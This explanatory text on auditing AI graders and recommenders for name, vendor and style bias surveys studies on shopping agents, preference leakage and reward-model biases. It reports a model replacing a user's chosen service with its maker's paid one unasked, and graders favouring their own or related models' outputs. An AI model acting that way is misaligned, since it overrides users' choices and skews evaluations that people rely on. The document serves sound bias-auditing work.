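A grader that compares products or bids may favour a familiar name. The basic test is to put different suppliers' names on the same offer and compare the results, as in the invented bid audit. The tester has to change the name everywhere, including in email addresses, product names and references to past contracts, or the grader may still recognise the original supplier.

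### Rotating names across offers and positions

If the grader sees several offers at once, the tester has to separate the effect of the name from the effects of the offer and its position in the list. With three names, three offers and three positions, three runs can be arranged so that each name appears once with each offer and once in each position.

| Run | Listed first | Listed second | Listed third |
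|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offer 1 from A | Offer 2 from B | Offer 3 from C |
| 2 | Offer 2 from C | Offer 3 from A | Offer 1 from B |
| 3 | Offer 3 from B | Offer 1 from C | Offer 2 from A |

Each name appears once on each offer and once in each position, so strong offers and favourable positions help all three names equally on average. Testing every combination would take 36 runs, but it would also show whether a name matters more on some offers than on others.

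On a web page, both the row and the column a product appears in can affect whether an AI agent chooses it. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) had AI shopping agents choose from eight products, shuffled at random into two rows of four. Moving a product from the bottom row to the top multiplied its odds of being chosen by about 3.4 with Claude Sonnet 4 and 2.8 with GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 also favoured the first column, while Claude favoured the middle two. Telling the agents to ignore position made no significant difference, so a tester has to rotate names through every position in the grid.

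### Real and invented names

Swapping two real names is realistic, but the grader may know relevant facts about either supplier. Invented names avoid that problem, but can't show whether the grader favours established firms. Pairing a real name with an invented one tests whether being known gives a supplier an advantage, provided the grader doesn't know the invented name.

Chu and Hou (2026), in *Incumbent Advantage*, screened the names of their invented skincare brands, dropping those with more than 100 Google results and then those that prompted any of the tested models to recall specific products. The remaining names still had associations. "EcoSun Essence", for example, suggests an environmentally friendly sunscreen.

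An earlier study shows how the effect of a brand's description can be confused with the effect of its name. Kamruzzaman, Nguyen and Kim (2024), in *Global is Good, Local is Bad?*, had four models complete sentences about shoes, clothes, drinks and electronics by choosing a positive, neutral or negative word. The models chose positive words more often for global brands than for local ones. But the sentences also described each brand as "a global brand" or "a local brand in Nigeria", so the models could have been responding to those descriptions rather than the names. The association was generally stronger when the researchers removed the names and kept only "global brand" and "local brand".

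The preference also depended on the user's country. When the prompt gave the country and said that both options cost the same, GPT-4o recommended the local brand 75% of the time, though almost never for electronics. Gemma-7B still chose the global brand 77% of the time. An audit that doesn't state a country could therefore misidentify which brands a model favors for actual customers.

### One known brand among nine invented ones

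Chu and Hou asked GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash to recommend a skincare product from a list for a 25-year-old programmer with oily skin. Each list had one real brand and nine invented ones, all with the same ingredients, price, 4.5-star rating and 5,000 reviews. The test covered moisturisers, exfoliants, sunscreens and cleansers, in English and Chinese. Of 720 planned trials, 48 didn't run and two gave unreadable answers. In all of the other 670, the model recommended the real brand.

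Choosing the same name every time doesn't necessarily mean a strong preference, as with the earlier grader that added 0.1 points to supplier A's bids. The trials also repeated only 24 combinations of model, language and product type, so they amount to far fewer than 670 independent tests. The products had matching specifications, but each had its own brief, neutral description. Differences between the descriptions could hardly explain a unanimous result, though a strict swap would also rotate the names across them.

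The models recommended EltaMD, the real brand, every time in the test, even though they listed it at most 20% of the time when asked in Chinese for their top five sunscreen brands. Slight familiarity may be enough to make a model favor a brand, or the models may have been avoiding unfamiliar names.

### How much better a rival has to be

In the next experiment, Chu and Hou offered one real and one invented brand and varied their specifications. The real brand was chosen about 97% of the time when the specifications were equally good or equally bad, but only 3% of the time when the invented brand was clearly better.

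They then improved the invented brand in small steps, one feature at a time. The table shows how often the models chose it.

| Feature improved | No advantage | Smallest advantage | Larger advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star rating | 6% | 64% | 75–77% |
| Price | 4% | 67% | 79–82% |
| Number of reviews | 4% | 80% | 87–90% |
| Ingredients | 4% | 77% | 77–86% |

The researchers draw a straight line between the first two columns to estimate that the invented brand would win half the time if it had 0.075 more stars, a 7.3% discount or 1.6 times as many reviews. They conclude that the real brand's advantage is fragile.

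That conclusion doesn't hold equally for all three models. When the invented brand had the smallest rating advantage, GPT-4o-mini chose it 92% of the time, Gemini 83%, and Claude 22%. Larger advantages raised Claude's rate to only about 42.5%, so it stayed below half at every rating tested.

Some of Claude's reluctance may have nothing to do with brands. In Allouah and colleagues' tests, an earlier version, Claude Sonnet 4, failed 28.7% of the time to choose a product rated 0.1 stars higher than otherwise identical alternatives. A tester should therefore give the same advantage to one of two invented brands. If Claude chooses the brand with the advantage 70% of the time in that test and 22% of the time against a real brand, the difference measures the effect of the real name.

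A further 14,395 trials varied quality, position and brand together. Product specifications explained 82.4% of the variation in rankings, position 6.5% and brand 1.2%. These shares depend heavily on the products included, which ranged from clearly poor to clearly good. Among products of medium quality, the real brand ranked 1.5 out of ten on average and the invented brands 5.6. Brand could therefore matter far more in a tender where the serious bids are close in quality.

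Chu and Hou repeated the main tests with USB cables and batteries. From lists of ten products with identical specifications, the models again chose the real brand in every valid trial. In pairs with identical specifications, the models chose an invented brand over the real one at most 1.7% of the time. When the invented brand had the smallest rating advantage tested, they chose it over Anker cables 43% of the time and over Duracell batteries 67% of the time.

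Promotional claims could also overcome the preference. With equal specifications, an invented brand that cited a fabricated clinical trial won 73% of the time, about as often as it would have with a rating 0.17 stars higher. In lists of ten, one invented brand with such a claim cut the real brand's share from 100% to 20%, but when all nine invented brands made the claim, the real brand's share was 94%. An audit that leaves different marketing copy in the offers could therefore miss a preference for the brand name.

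Testing the model alone can also give misleading results about the system around it. Chu and Hou added a simple search step that passed only the five most relevant of the ten products to the model. Without promotional claims, the real brand was never among the five, so the model never recommended it.

### Shopping agents, software tools and bids

Studies of purchasing decisions often measure which products a model chooses without isolating the effect of the brand name. Allouah and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 chose one Fitbit watch 45% of the time, compared with about 25% for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They randomised prices, ratings, reviews and labels such as "Sponsored", but kept each brand name with its own product. Their statistical model uses a single term for the rest of each product's appeal, which combines the brand with the picture, description and features.

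Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasBusters*, came closer to a name swap. They gave seven models sets of five online tools that did the same job, such as forecasting the weather, and sent each request five times, rotating the list each time. To measure bias, they calculated the share of choices that would have to move to make the split even. If five tools received 40%, 30%, 10%, 10% and 10% of the choices, that share would be 30%. The actual share averaged between 25% and 37% across the models.

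The tools' names accounted for the smaller part of this effect. Swapping the descriptions of the most and least popular tools shifted about a third of Gemini 2.5 Flash's choices, while replacing or shuffling only the names had smaller and less consistent effects. Without these extra tests, a preference for well-matched descriptions would have looked like a preference for certain providers. An even split is the right standard only if the tools are equally good, but tools that do the same job may differ in speed or reliability.

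Research preprints seem to include no controlled study of AI bid scoring, although buyers may have run private tests. The nearest evidence comes from broader audits of company names. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs* (Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu, 2026) used names as controlled probes and found that models favoured Western companies and penalised defence and pharmaceutical firms. *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues, 2026) found that Gemini and GPT markedly favoured American entities, while DeepSeek was more balanced. These results suggest which names to test in a bid audit, but not how many points a name would add to a detailed bid.

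### Cloud and software providers

When a model writes code, it often has to choose whose services the program will use. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Hand*, gave seven models 17,014 programming requests covering 30 uses, such as speech recognition and cloud hosting. DeepSeek-V2.5 used Google's services in 98.6% of its speech-recognition programs. For cloud hosting, the models used Amazon more than 30% of the time and Microsoft Azure 2% of the time, although the two companies had 32% and 23% of the market, according to a market report.

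These counts don't isolate a preference for a name. A model may choose a service because it is free, needs less code or has better documentation, and market share doesn't measure any of those. To isolate the name's effect, a tester could describe two fictional services with identical features and swap the providers' names.

Zhang and colleagues also gave the models code that already used one provider and asked them to do something else, such as fix a bug. The models replaced the provider without being asked in 2.0% of 571,057 responses. These replacements are better evidence of a problem because the user had already chosen a provider. In the case that prompted the study, Gemini 1.5 Flash replaced a free speech-recognition tool with Google's paid service.

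That case raises the question of whether models favour their own makers. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (2026) found that they did when writing code, by up to 39.2 percentage points in agentic work. It warns that this does not prove self-preference, because the competing services differed in popularity and maturity. *DecisionBench* (2026) measured how often agents delegated work to models from the same company. GPT-5.5 did so 3.65 times as often as expected by chance, though in only 52 delegations, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did so less often than chance. Chance is a fair baseline only if all the available models suit the work equally well.

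Models may favour some of their maker's products and not others. In Parikh (2026), *How Language Models Learn Taste*, Anthropic's models recommended Claude in 92% of their answers about AI assistants, while other companies' models recommended it in 15%. But Google's models recommended Google search and Chrome less often than other companies' models did.

### When the grader's maker is also a competitor

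The same conflict of interest arises when a company's model grades work by that company's other models. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) examined a benchmark in which nine AI agents wrote research papers and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra checked the papers' integrity, for example whether the reported numbers matched the experiments. They had Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the 135 papers. The table shows the average share of integrity criteria that each grader marked as failed.

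| Maker of the agent | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 3.5% | 1.3% | −2.2 points |
| Anthropic | 16.7% | 8.1% | −8.6 points |
| Open-weight developers | 27.6% | 23.9% | −3.8 points |

Claude was more lenient overall. It passed 12 papers, and GPT passed six. A tester can look for a vendor effect by comparing how much more lenient Claude was than GPT with each group of agents. This gap was 6.4 points larger for Anthropic's agents than for OpenAI's, as one would expect if each grader favoured its own maker's agents, but the variation between the three groups wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.26).

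OpenAI's agents had low failure rates, which also limited how many percentage points Claude could take off them. Proportionally, Claude cut OpenAI's failures by 63% and Anthropic's by 51%, so by that measure it was more lenient toward OpenAI's agents. The two graders ran in different software with different access to files, so even a significant result wouldn't have shown that the vendor was responsible.

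Both graders rated OpenAI's agents best. A program that doesn't use a language model supports that ranking. It tried to trace numbers in the papers to the agents' result files, and confirmed an average of 76% and 63% of them for the two OpenAI agents. The averages for the other agents ranged from 8% to 17%. GPT's high marks for OpenAI's agents therefore probably reflect a real difference, at least in part.

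In a test at Visa, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026, *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior*) had models from five companies explain the payment risks of different kinds of business. Each model then graded all five sets of explanations, both with and without the names of the models that wrote them. With names shown, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored its own work 0.77 points out of ten above the other graders' average, while GPT-5.1 scored its own 0.33 points below. Hiding the names shrank the five models' gaps by about a quarter on average and reversed none of them.

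Gemini also gave several other models generous scores, so self-preference doesn't fully explain the remaining gaps. The prompt told each grader to score the work ten times and report the average itself, so the scores may not reflect ten separate runs. GPT's score for its own work almost exactly matched the average from 26 payment experts who didn't know who had written it, while Gemini's score for its own work was 1.14 points higher than the experts' average.

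### Reputation or prejudice

A real supplier's name carries information that an invented one lacks. The grader may have learned from its training data how reliable the supplier is, how long it has been in business and what its customers complain about. Using such facts can be good judgement if they are accurate and relevant. Chu and Hou acknowledge that their tests combine the effect of a familiar name with the effect of everything the models had learned about the brand.

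Even their unanimous result could reflect sensible choices. A 4.5-star rating is more believable for a brand that appears in the model's training data, and choosing it costs the buyer nothing extra when the prices are equal.

They argue that the models weren't simply penalising unknown names, because a small advantage was enough to overcome the preference and because Anker was harder to beat than Duracell. The difference between the two brands suggests that the particular brand matters. But the small advantage shows only that the preference was weak on average, and a mild penalty for unknown names would be just as easy to overcome. As with source labels, scoring the offer with no name would help show which of the two names affects the score.

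Other designs can help separate reputation from prejudice.

| Design | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Give both suppliers the same reliability record | Whether the name matters beyond those facts | The grader may know other relevant facts |
| Swap two equally well-known names | Whether a preference remains without a difference in familiarity | The suppliers may have different records |
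| Improve the rival's offer until the choice changes | How much the name is worth | It doesn't explain why |

Suppose a grader scores a known supplier's bid 0.8 points above an identical one from an unknown supplier. The tester then adds the same audited record of on-time deliveries to both bids, and the gap falls to 0.2. Most of the preference probably came from the grader using the supplier's name to infer missing information about delivery. As a control, the tester can instead add an irrelevant fact of similar length to both bids. The tester can also give the known supplier the worse record, since a grader that uses the name only to infer missing information should then prefer the unknown supplier.

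A tester can find equally well-known suppliers by asking the grader several times to list leading ones and counting how often each name appears. But the brand a model names most often isn't always the one it recommends. Parikh found that models usually say Nike when asked to name a running-shoe brand, but Brooks when asked to recommend one and then pick. The most common answer differed between the two prompts in 26 of 42 product categories. The tester therefore also has to match suppliers on price, quality and complaints, using public data.

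A tester can improve the rival's offer until the grader switches, then compare the improvement needed with the value of the known supplier's reliability. Suppose an unknown supplier is four percentage points more likely to fail, and a failure would cost the buyer half the contract price. The expected cost of the extra risk is 0.04 × 50% = 2% of the price. If the grader switches only when the unknown supplier is 7% cheaper, the discount it requires is five percentage points larger than the risk justifies, unless the known supplier has other advantages.

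Studies give mixed evidence on whether models' preferences for a source or brand reflect relevant reputation. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) reports that models prefer papers from ACL, a computational linguistics conference, when the subject is language, and from CVPR, a computer vision conference, when it is vision. The models seem to be using each conference's reputation in its field, since a general preference for either name wouldn't change with the subject. By contrast, the models in Kamruzzaman and colleagues' study preferred "global" to "local" brands even when no company was named, so they can't have been relying on a particular company's record.

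Repetition may also create a preference. Blankenstein and colleagues gave a small model extra training on text filled with one tool's name and description, and the model's use of that tool rose from 0.6% to 12.8%, although the tool itself hadn't improved. This was still below the 20% that an even split among five tools would give, so familiarity only partly explains the model's choices.

The rules of the decision determine whether a supplier's reputation should count. If a tender requires graders to judge only the submitted documents, even an accurate reputation shouldn't affect the score, so a simple name swap is the right test. If the buyer wants past performance to count, the documents can include each supplier's record, which lets the suppliers check and dispute the facts.

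## Training-data biases that the swap does not touch

A name swap measures only what the name does to the score. A grader may also favour a supplier's usual way of writing, which stays in the text whichever name is on it. Write the score of a bid as

score = quality + a(label) + b(style)

where a is the number of points the grader adds for the supplier's name and b the number it adds for the style of the text. Quality and b are the same in both versions of a bid, so they cancel in the paired difference, which leaves a(first name) − a(second name).

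Suppose a is zero for every name, and b is 0.6 for supplier A's house style and zero for supplier B's. Each supplier submits a bid of quality 7.

| | Named as A's bid | Named as B's bid | Paired difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text written by A | 7.6 | 7.6 | 0 |
| Text written by B | 7.0 | 7.0 | 0 |

The test finds no bias because the names do not affect the grader's scores. But A still gains 0.6 points on every bid it writes, so the grader does not treat the two suppliers alike. Testing more bids would only make the finding of no bias look firmer.

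The two rows differ by 0.6 points, but the scores alone can't show whether A's bids are better. If the tester can describe A's style, say as heavy use of bullet points, they can measure its effect with rewritten pairs. A style that nobody has thought to describe is harder to test. Graders can learn such preferences from imbalances in people's choices, as with jargon and lists, and from text that other models wrote.

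### Preference leakage

Developers often train a new model (the student) on answers written by an existing one (the teacher), because this is cheaper than paying people to write them. The student picks up the teacher's habits of style and format. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a grader favours students whose teacher is the grader itself or a related model.

Three models served as both teachers and graders: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. Each teacher answered the same 30,000 questions. The researchers then trained copies of two small models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, on each teacher's answers. They started from versions that had not been trained to follow instructions, because instruction-trained versions might already have learned from another model's answers. The graders then compared the trained copies' answers to questions from two standard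 tests, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

The measure compares how two graders treat the same student. Let W₁ be the share of comparisons a student wins when its own teacher is the grader, and W₂ the share it wins when the rival student's teacher is. The preference leakage score is the average, over the two students, of

(W₁ − W₂) / (W₁ + W₂)

If each student wins 60% of the time when its own teacher grades and 40% when the other teacher does, the score is 20%. A student's real quality raises both W₁ and W₂, so quality alone doesn't produce a high score.

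| Pair of teachers | Mistral students | Qwen students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

Li and colleagues conclude that graders favour their own students in most pairs. But all four large scores involve Gemini, and Gemini's preference for its own student could have produced them alone. If GPT-4o chose each student half the time and Gemini chose its own student 70% of the time, the score would be about 21%. The scores near zero are also ambiguous, because GPT-4o and Llama may have no preference between their students or may both prefer the same one.

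The researchers then varied the relation between teacher and grader, using the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini.

| Relation | What the researchers did | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | GPT-4o taught one student and graded both | 23.6% |
| Inheritance | A model trained on the grader's answers became the teacher | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family, same series | GPT-4o taught and GPT-4 Turbo graded | 8.9% |
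| Same family, different series | GPT-4o taught and GPT-3.5 Turbo graded | 2.8% |

They did the same with the matching Gemini models in each row. The inheritance result matters most for an auditor, because the preference barely weakened when it passed through an intermediate model. It was no weaker when the intermediate model answered new questions rather than its training questions. A student's developer might therefore name a teacher that has no obvious connection to the grader.

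The low score in the last row may also be due to GPT-3.5 Turbo being a weaker grader. A grader that often guesses will split its choices more evenly, whatever its preferences.

The score also depended on how the student learned. It fell from 23.6% to 5.2% when the teacher only chose between other models' answers and the student trained on those choices. It was slightly negative (−2.7%) when the student only saw four of the teacher's answers as examples in its prompt. When the researchers mixed the teacher's answers with text from other sources, the score rose with the teacher's share, with no clear threshold below which the effect disappeared.

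### Why hiding the names does not help

The graders in this study compared unnamed answers, so there was no label to hide or swap. In the formula, a was already zero, leaving only b. The graders also seem not to have recognized their own students' answers. When asked directly whether an answer came from their own student, the three models were right 41% to 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They did no better when shown two answers at once. A tester therefore can't rule out this kind of bias by asking the grader who wrote the text.

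A small text classifier trained on the three students' answers identified which student had written a new answer 82.4% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. To find out which features mattered, Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to remove one kind of feature at a time.

| Rewriting | GPT-4o and Gemini | Llama and Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.5% | 18.8% |
| Style removed | 9.0% | 14.6% |
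| Format removed | 9.8% | 14.5% |
| Wording changed | 11.2% | 18.2% |

Style and format explain part of the effect, but much of it remains after each rewrite. The rewriting model also has its own style, which would make the two students' answers more alike regardless of what it was told to remove. The drops are therefore better evidence about how the preference is passed on in general than about which feature transmits it.

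### Scoring every word

A tester who doesn't know what style to suspect can try a much broader set of outputs. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten public reward models score every possible one-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and then sorted the tokens by score. There were about 256,000 tokens for the models built on Gemma and 128,000 for those built on Llama 3, including parts of words, emoji and fragments of code.

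This search uses only scores, so anyone with black-box access to a reward model and a large enough budget could run it. A tester who doesn't have the model's list of tokens could use a dictionary. Longer answers are harder to search this way, since scoring every two-token answer with Gemma's vocabulary would take about 66 billion runs. For those, the researchers used a gradient-based method, which requires access to the weights.

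The search found preferences that few people would have thought to list. One Gemma-based model ranked "sonder", a word coined in 2012 for the realisation that strangers have lives as complex as one's own, just below "love". More worryingly, the same model scored "blacks" about as low as "killers", and a Llama-based model from the same developer ranked "homosexuals" second from last in its vocabulary.

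A low score alone isn't good evidence of prejudice, since nearly every token is a bad answer to that question. The researchers therefore compared the models with EloEverything, a website where people choose which of two things they rank higher. Its users ranked "Black people" about 200th among more than 7,000 items, while the reward models' average rank for it was 6,591st. The comparison is rough because the website's users are volunteers and see pictures with the items, but those differences probably don't explain such a large gap. The researchers suspect that the training data mentioned these groups mostly in answers that people had rejected as harmful.

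### Preferences inherited from the base model

In the 2026 study that compared "Freedom" with "Love", Christian and colleagues measured how far reward models keep the preferences of the models they are built on. They used two groups of words from a psychologists' dictionary. Agency words, such as "success" and "skills", concern individual goals, while communion words, such as "friends" and "family", concern relationships.

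The researchers asked the same ten reward models 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. Llama-based models ranked agency words higher as answers about the best thing, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. For the worst thing, the pattern reversed. The reversal is evidence against the explanation that the models were just scoring familiar words higher, because they would then have favoured the same words both times. The averages for the two bases were about 0.4 standard deviations apart (effect sizes of 0.40 to 0.43).

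These ten models came from several developers who used different data, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the base model. To isolate it, the researchers trained their own reward models on Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using identical preference data and settings. The same gap appeared. It was widest at the start of training, narrowed over roughly the first third, and then stayed about the same.

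More data narrowed the gap further, but in runs with 13,000 to 106,000 preference pairs, it took about 100,000 to largely remove the difference between Llama and Gemma. Even then, a third base model, Qwen 2.5 3B, still differed from both, favouring communion words even more than Gemma did. Two public reward models also showed a large gap after training on more than 630,000 pairs. Their developers had used a method that deliberately preserves the base model's ability to generate text, which may have preserved its preferences as well.

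The base models showed the pattern before they were trained to score answers. Llama gave agency words relatively higher probabilities than Gemma did, both before and after it was trained to follow instructions. The preference must therefore predate the reward-model training, although the study doesn't identify which texts it came from.

A supplier swap would miss this preference. If one bid emphasises independence and another emphasises partnership, swapping the supplier names leaves that wording unchanged. It is unclear how much the wording would affect the score of a whole bid, because the 2025 study found similar patterns in optimised answers of up to nine tokens, while a bid has thousands.

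### Graders that share a bias

Comparing a Llama-based grader with a Gemma-based one can reveal a preference that only one of them has, but not one they share. Suppose three graders score supplier A's bid, whose quality is 7. All three add 0.6 points for A's style, and their individual errors are +0.3, −0.2 and −0.1, so the scores are 7.9, 7.4 and 7.5. Averaging the scores gives 7.6, which cancels the individual errors but keeps the full 0.6. Subtracting one score from another cancels the 0.6 and leaves only the difference between individual errors, so the graders appear to agree closely.

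How often graders make the same mistakes is therefore an important question. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models had to say whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli counted a verdict as an error if it differed from the majority of 100 people. If k graders' errors have an average correlation of r, the panel is worth about

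k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent votes. The average correlation was 0.391, which gives 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.2 votes. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of graders would be worth only 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Independent graders of the same accuracy would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. Some of this gap comes from the choice of sentences, since at least 80% of the people agreed on only 179 of the 1,000 pairs. But even on those clearer pairs, the nine models were worth only 2.7 independent votes.

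Correlated errors can come from a shared preference or from items that are difficult for all the graders. On the items that all nine models got wrong, about half of the errors were false verdicts of contradiction, although contradictions made up only 16.5% of the correct answers. This suggests a shared preference, because difficulty alone would not obviously explain why the errors lean towards one verdict.

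The usual advice is to choose graders from different families, but the evidence on how much this helps is mixed. In Kohli's panel, errors correlated at about 0.44 within a family and 0.39 between families. Each of the three most similar pairs combined graders from different families, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest at 0.60. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used a panel to check product data for online shops, found a larger difference, 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them. Its 21 combinations of model and prompt were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. In that panel, adding a grader from a new family was therefore more useful than adding a new prompt for an existing grader, but the new grader's errors were still far from independent.

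Asking the same grader again helps even less. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) found in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* that a small Qwen model's accuracy on a set of difficult comparisons was 46.3% with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. Across the Qwen models they tested, errors on repeated votes correlated at 0.94 or more.

Many AI graders may share a length bias. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, had 151 people and three AI graders (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) rate the verbosity of 25 models' answers, using statements about padding such as needless preambles and disclaimers. A model's average rating correlated with the number of words it wrote at 0.87 for the AI graders and 0.44 for people, so the AI graders seem to have relied more on length than people did. Contreras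 points out that checking whether graders agree wouldn't expose this, because graders that all count words will agree.

Comparing 0.87 with 0.44 exaggerates the difference, though. People rated only 300 of the 2,500 answers, and their averages had a reliability of 0.31. Ratings that noisy can't correlate with anything at much more than √0.31, or 0.56. Correcting for the noise by dividing 0.44 by 0.56 gives an estimated correlation of 0.79, close to the graders' 0.87. The argument about agreement still holds, but these data are weak evidence that people and AI graders judge verbosity very differently.

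### Finding evidence beyond the swap

The evidence a tester needs depends on where the preference comes from and how many graders have it.

| Possible preference | Evidence that could expose it |
|---|---|
| For students of the grader or its relatives | Graders from unrelated families, records of what the students trained on |
| For words that the base model favours | Graders built on other bases, a search over all words, counts of words in training data |
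| For a style that every available grader favours | A measure of quality that uses no AI grader |
| For a known cue, on items with no second version to compare | The grader's internal activity |

**Independent measures of quality** are the most general remedy, because they supply the difference in quality, which the scores alone can't separate from b. They include answers known to be correct, tests a program must pass, delivery records, and ratings by specialists who don't know who wrote the text. If specialists give suppliers A and B the same average while the grader puts A 0.6 points ahead, the grader is rewarding something the specialists aren't.

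Li and colleagues used human judgements in this way for GPT-4 and some older models that they class as its students, such as Vicuna and Alpaca. They calculated how often GPT-4 chose the student's answer when people preferred the other one, then subtracted how often it made the opposite mistake. The difference was 17.8 percentage points in the students' favour, which is some evidence of leakage that doesn't depend on Gemini. Changing the prompt or paraphrasing the answers made the difference slightly larger, while asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced it to 15.6. Adjusting the verdicts with a separate set of examples reduced it to 7.3.

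An imprecise measure of quality can make a fair grader look biased. Suppose the grader is fair, A's bids are one point better than B's on average, and half of the variation in the specialists' ratings within each supplier's bids is noise. A regression that adjusts the grader's scores for those ratings will remove only half of the real difference and report a bias of 0.5 points toward A. Comparing the gap between the suppliers' average scores from the grader with the gap between their average ratings from the specialists avoids this error, provided the specialists and the grader use the scale in the same way. This comparison can still miss a preference that the specialists share with the grader, which is a real risk with features such as flattery.

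If a grader prefers a word, name or phrase because of repetition in training, the score should rise with the number of times the grader has seen it. Christian and colleagues (2025) had no access to the training data, so they used published English word frequencies. More common words scored higher in most of the ten reward models, even as answers to a question about the worst thing ever. But positive words are also more common. When the researchers allowed for that, the effect remained significant in five of the ten models for the "greatest" question, two for "best" and eight for "worst".

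A tester could similarly count a supplier's documents in public collections of web text, though a correlation wouldn't show that the repetition caused the preference. To check for leakage, the tester would need to know which model wrote the student's training data, information that developers seldom publish.

When a grader's weights are public, a tester can examine its internal activity, as *Inside the Unfair Judge* does. The study gave graders the same answer with and without irrelevant cues, such as a note that the answer's author was an extremist or that most reviewers disliked the answer. In three of the graders (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 14B and Gemma 3 12B), it also recorded the activity at the last token before the score. At each layer of the network, this activity is a long list of numbers, h. The difference in h between the two versions, summarised over many pairs, gives a direction v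 associated with the cue.

To check that the direction affects the score, the researchers changed the activity directly:

h′ = h + αv

With a positive α, answers without the cue received scores like those of answers with it. With a negative α, answers with the cue went back to roughly their original scores. Random directions of the same size had less than about a tenth of the effect. Researchers can therefore cause biased scores by manipulating the direction, though the grader may normally reach those scores in other ways too.

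These directions also predicted when a cue would lower an answer's score by at least one point. On three sets of questions not used to find them, the prediction had an AUC of 0.82, meaning it would rank a randomly chosen penalised case above a randomly chosen fair one 82% of the time. A language model that saw only the text had an AUC of 0.63. Once testers have the directions for a grader, they can flag suspect scores without making a second version of every item.

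Finding the directions still requires counterfactual pairs. The researchers fitted the directions only to pairs in which the cue had moved the score by at least two points. In the bid example, A's name never moves the score, so swapping it would give the tester no usable pairs. The tester would first have to describe A's style well enough to add or remove it, and could then measure its effect from the scores alone.

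A direction fitted to a different cue might still give a hint. When the researchers used one bias's direction in place of another's, the effect on scores was 2 to 2.5 times smaller than with the correct direction, but 2.8 to 4.5 times larger than with a random one.

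## Preferences that appear only in some circumstances

A supplier's name can affect a grader's scores for one kind of bid and have no effect on the rest. Suppose the grader in the invented audit adds 3 points to any hospital-software bid under supplier A's name, and treats the names alike on every other bid. If hospital software makes up 1% of bids, the average effect is 0.01 × 3 = 0.03 points. With the standard deviation of 1.5 points used earlier, detecting that average with 80% power would take about

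n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1.5/0.03)² = 19,600

pairs made from randomly chosen bids. Among hospital-software bids alone, the effect is the full 3 points, and about five pairs are enough.

If 1% of bids are for hospital software, a random sample of 200 bids would contain two of them on average, and 13% of such samples would contain none (0.99²⁰⁰ = 0.13). If the category made up 0.1% of bids, 82% of samples would contain none. Picking out the largest score differences wouldn't help much, because if the differences follow a bell curve, about nine of the 200 bids would differ by 3 points or more through ordinary variation.

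Sampling by category needs far fewer pairs. Testing five pairs from each of 100 categories, 500 in total, would detect the 3-point preference with 80% power even after a Bonferroni correction for 100 tests, if scores vary about equally in every category. But the categories have to match the preference. If the tester grouped hospital software with nine other equally common kinds of software, the average effect within the group would be 0.3 points, and detecting it would take 196 pairs from that group.

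### Averages that hide opposite effects

Opposite preferences can cancel out in an average, as in the earlier example of software and building contracts. In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.0 Flash score out of 10 how well each of 10,800 invented freelancer profiles fit each of 16 project descriptions. Profiles with Arabic-sounding men's names scored only 0.001 points higher on average than those with European men's names. Depending on the rest of the profile, the same change of name raised the score in some cases and lowered it in others.

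| Candidate | Effect of an Arabic-sounding name |
|---|---|
| Matches the project in every respect | −0.026 |
| Matches except for too little experience | +0.045 |
| Matches except for having no record on the platform | −0.094 |

Hoffmann and colleagues conclude that audits should examine such combinations as well as averages. But the effects they found are too small to matter much, since too little experience alone lowered a candidate's score by 2.25 points.

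The language of the question can also reverse a preference. *Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) had seven models choose between a right and a wrong answer to an exam question, one in English and the other in another language. Most models leaned towards the English answer when the question was in English. When the question was in the other language, one model still leaned towards English almost every time, while another leaned towards the language of the question. An average over both kinds of question would show no preference for a grader that favours whichever answer matches the question's language.

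When both answers were in the same language, the models judged English answers more accurately than answers in most other languages. This gap, which measures accuracy rather than preference, was smallest in mathematics and engineering and largest in subjects such as psychology and economics. A test that used only mathematics questions would have understated it.

*Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) found that eight graders gave identical content different scores in different languages. The language models among them gave their highest scores in languages such as Hindi and Hebrew and their lowest in some Western European languages, including Italian, French and Spanish. A tester should therefore keep both versions of a pair in the same language and repeat the test in each language the grader will receive.

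### Realistic details in hiring tests

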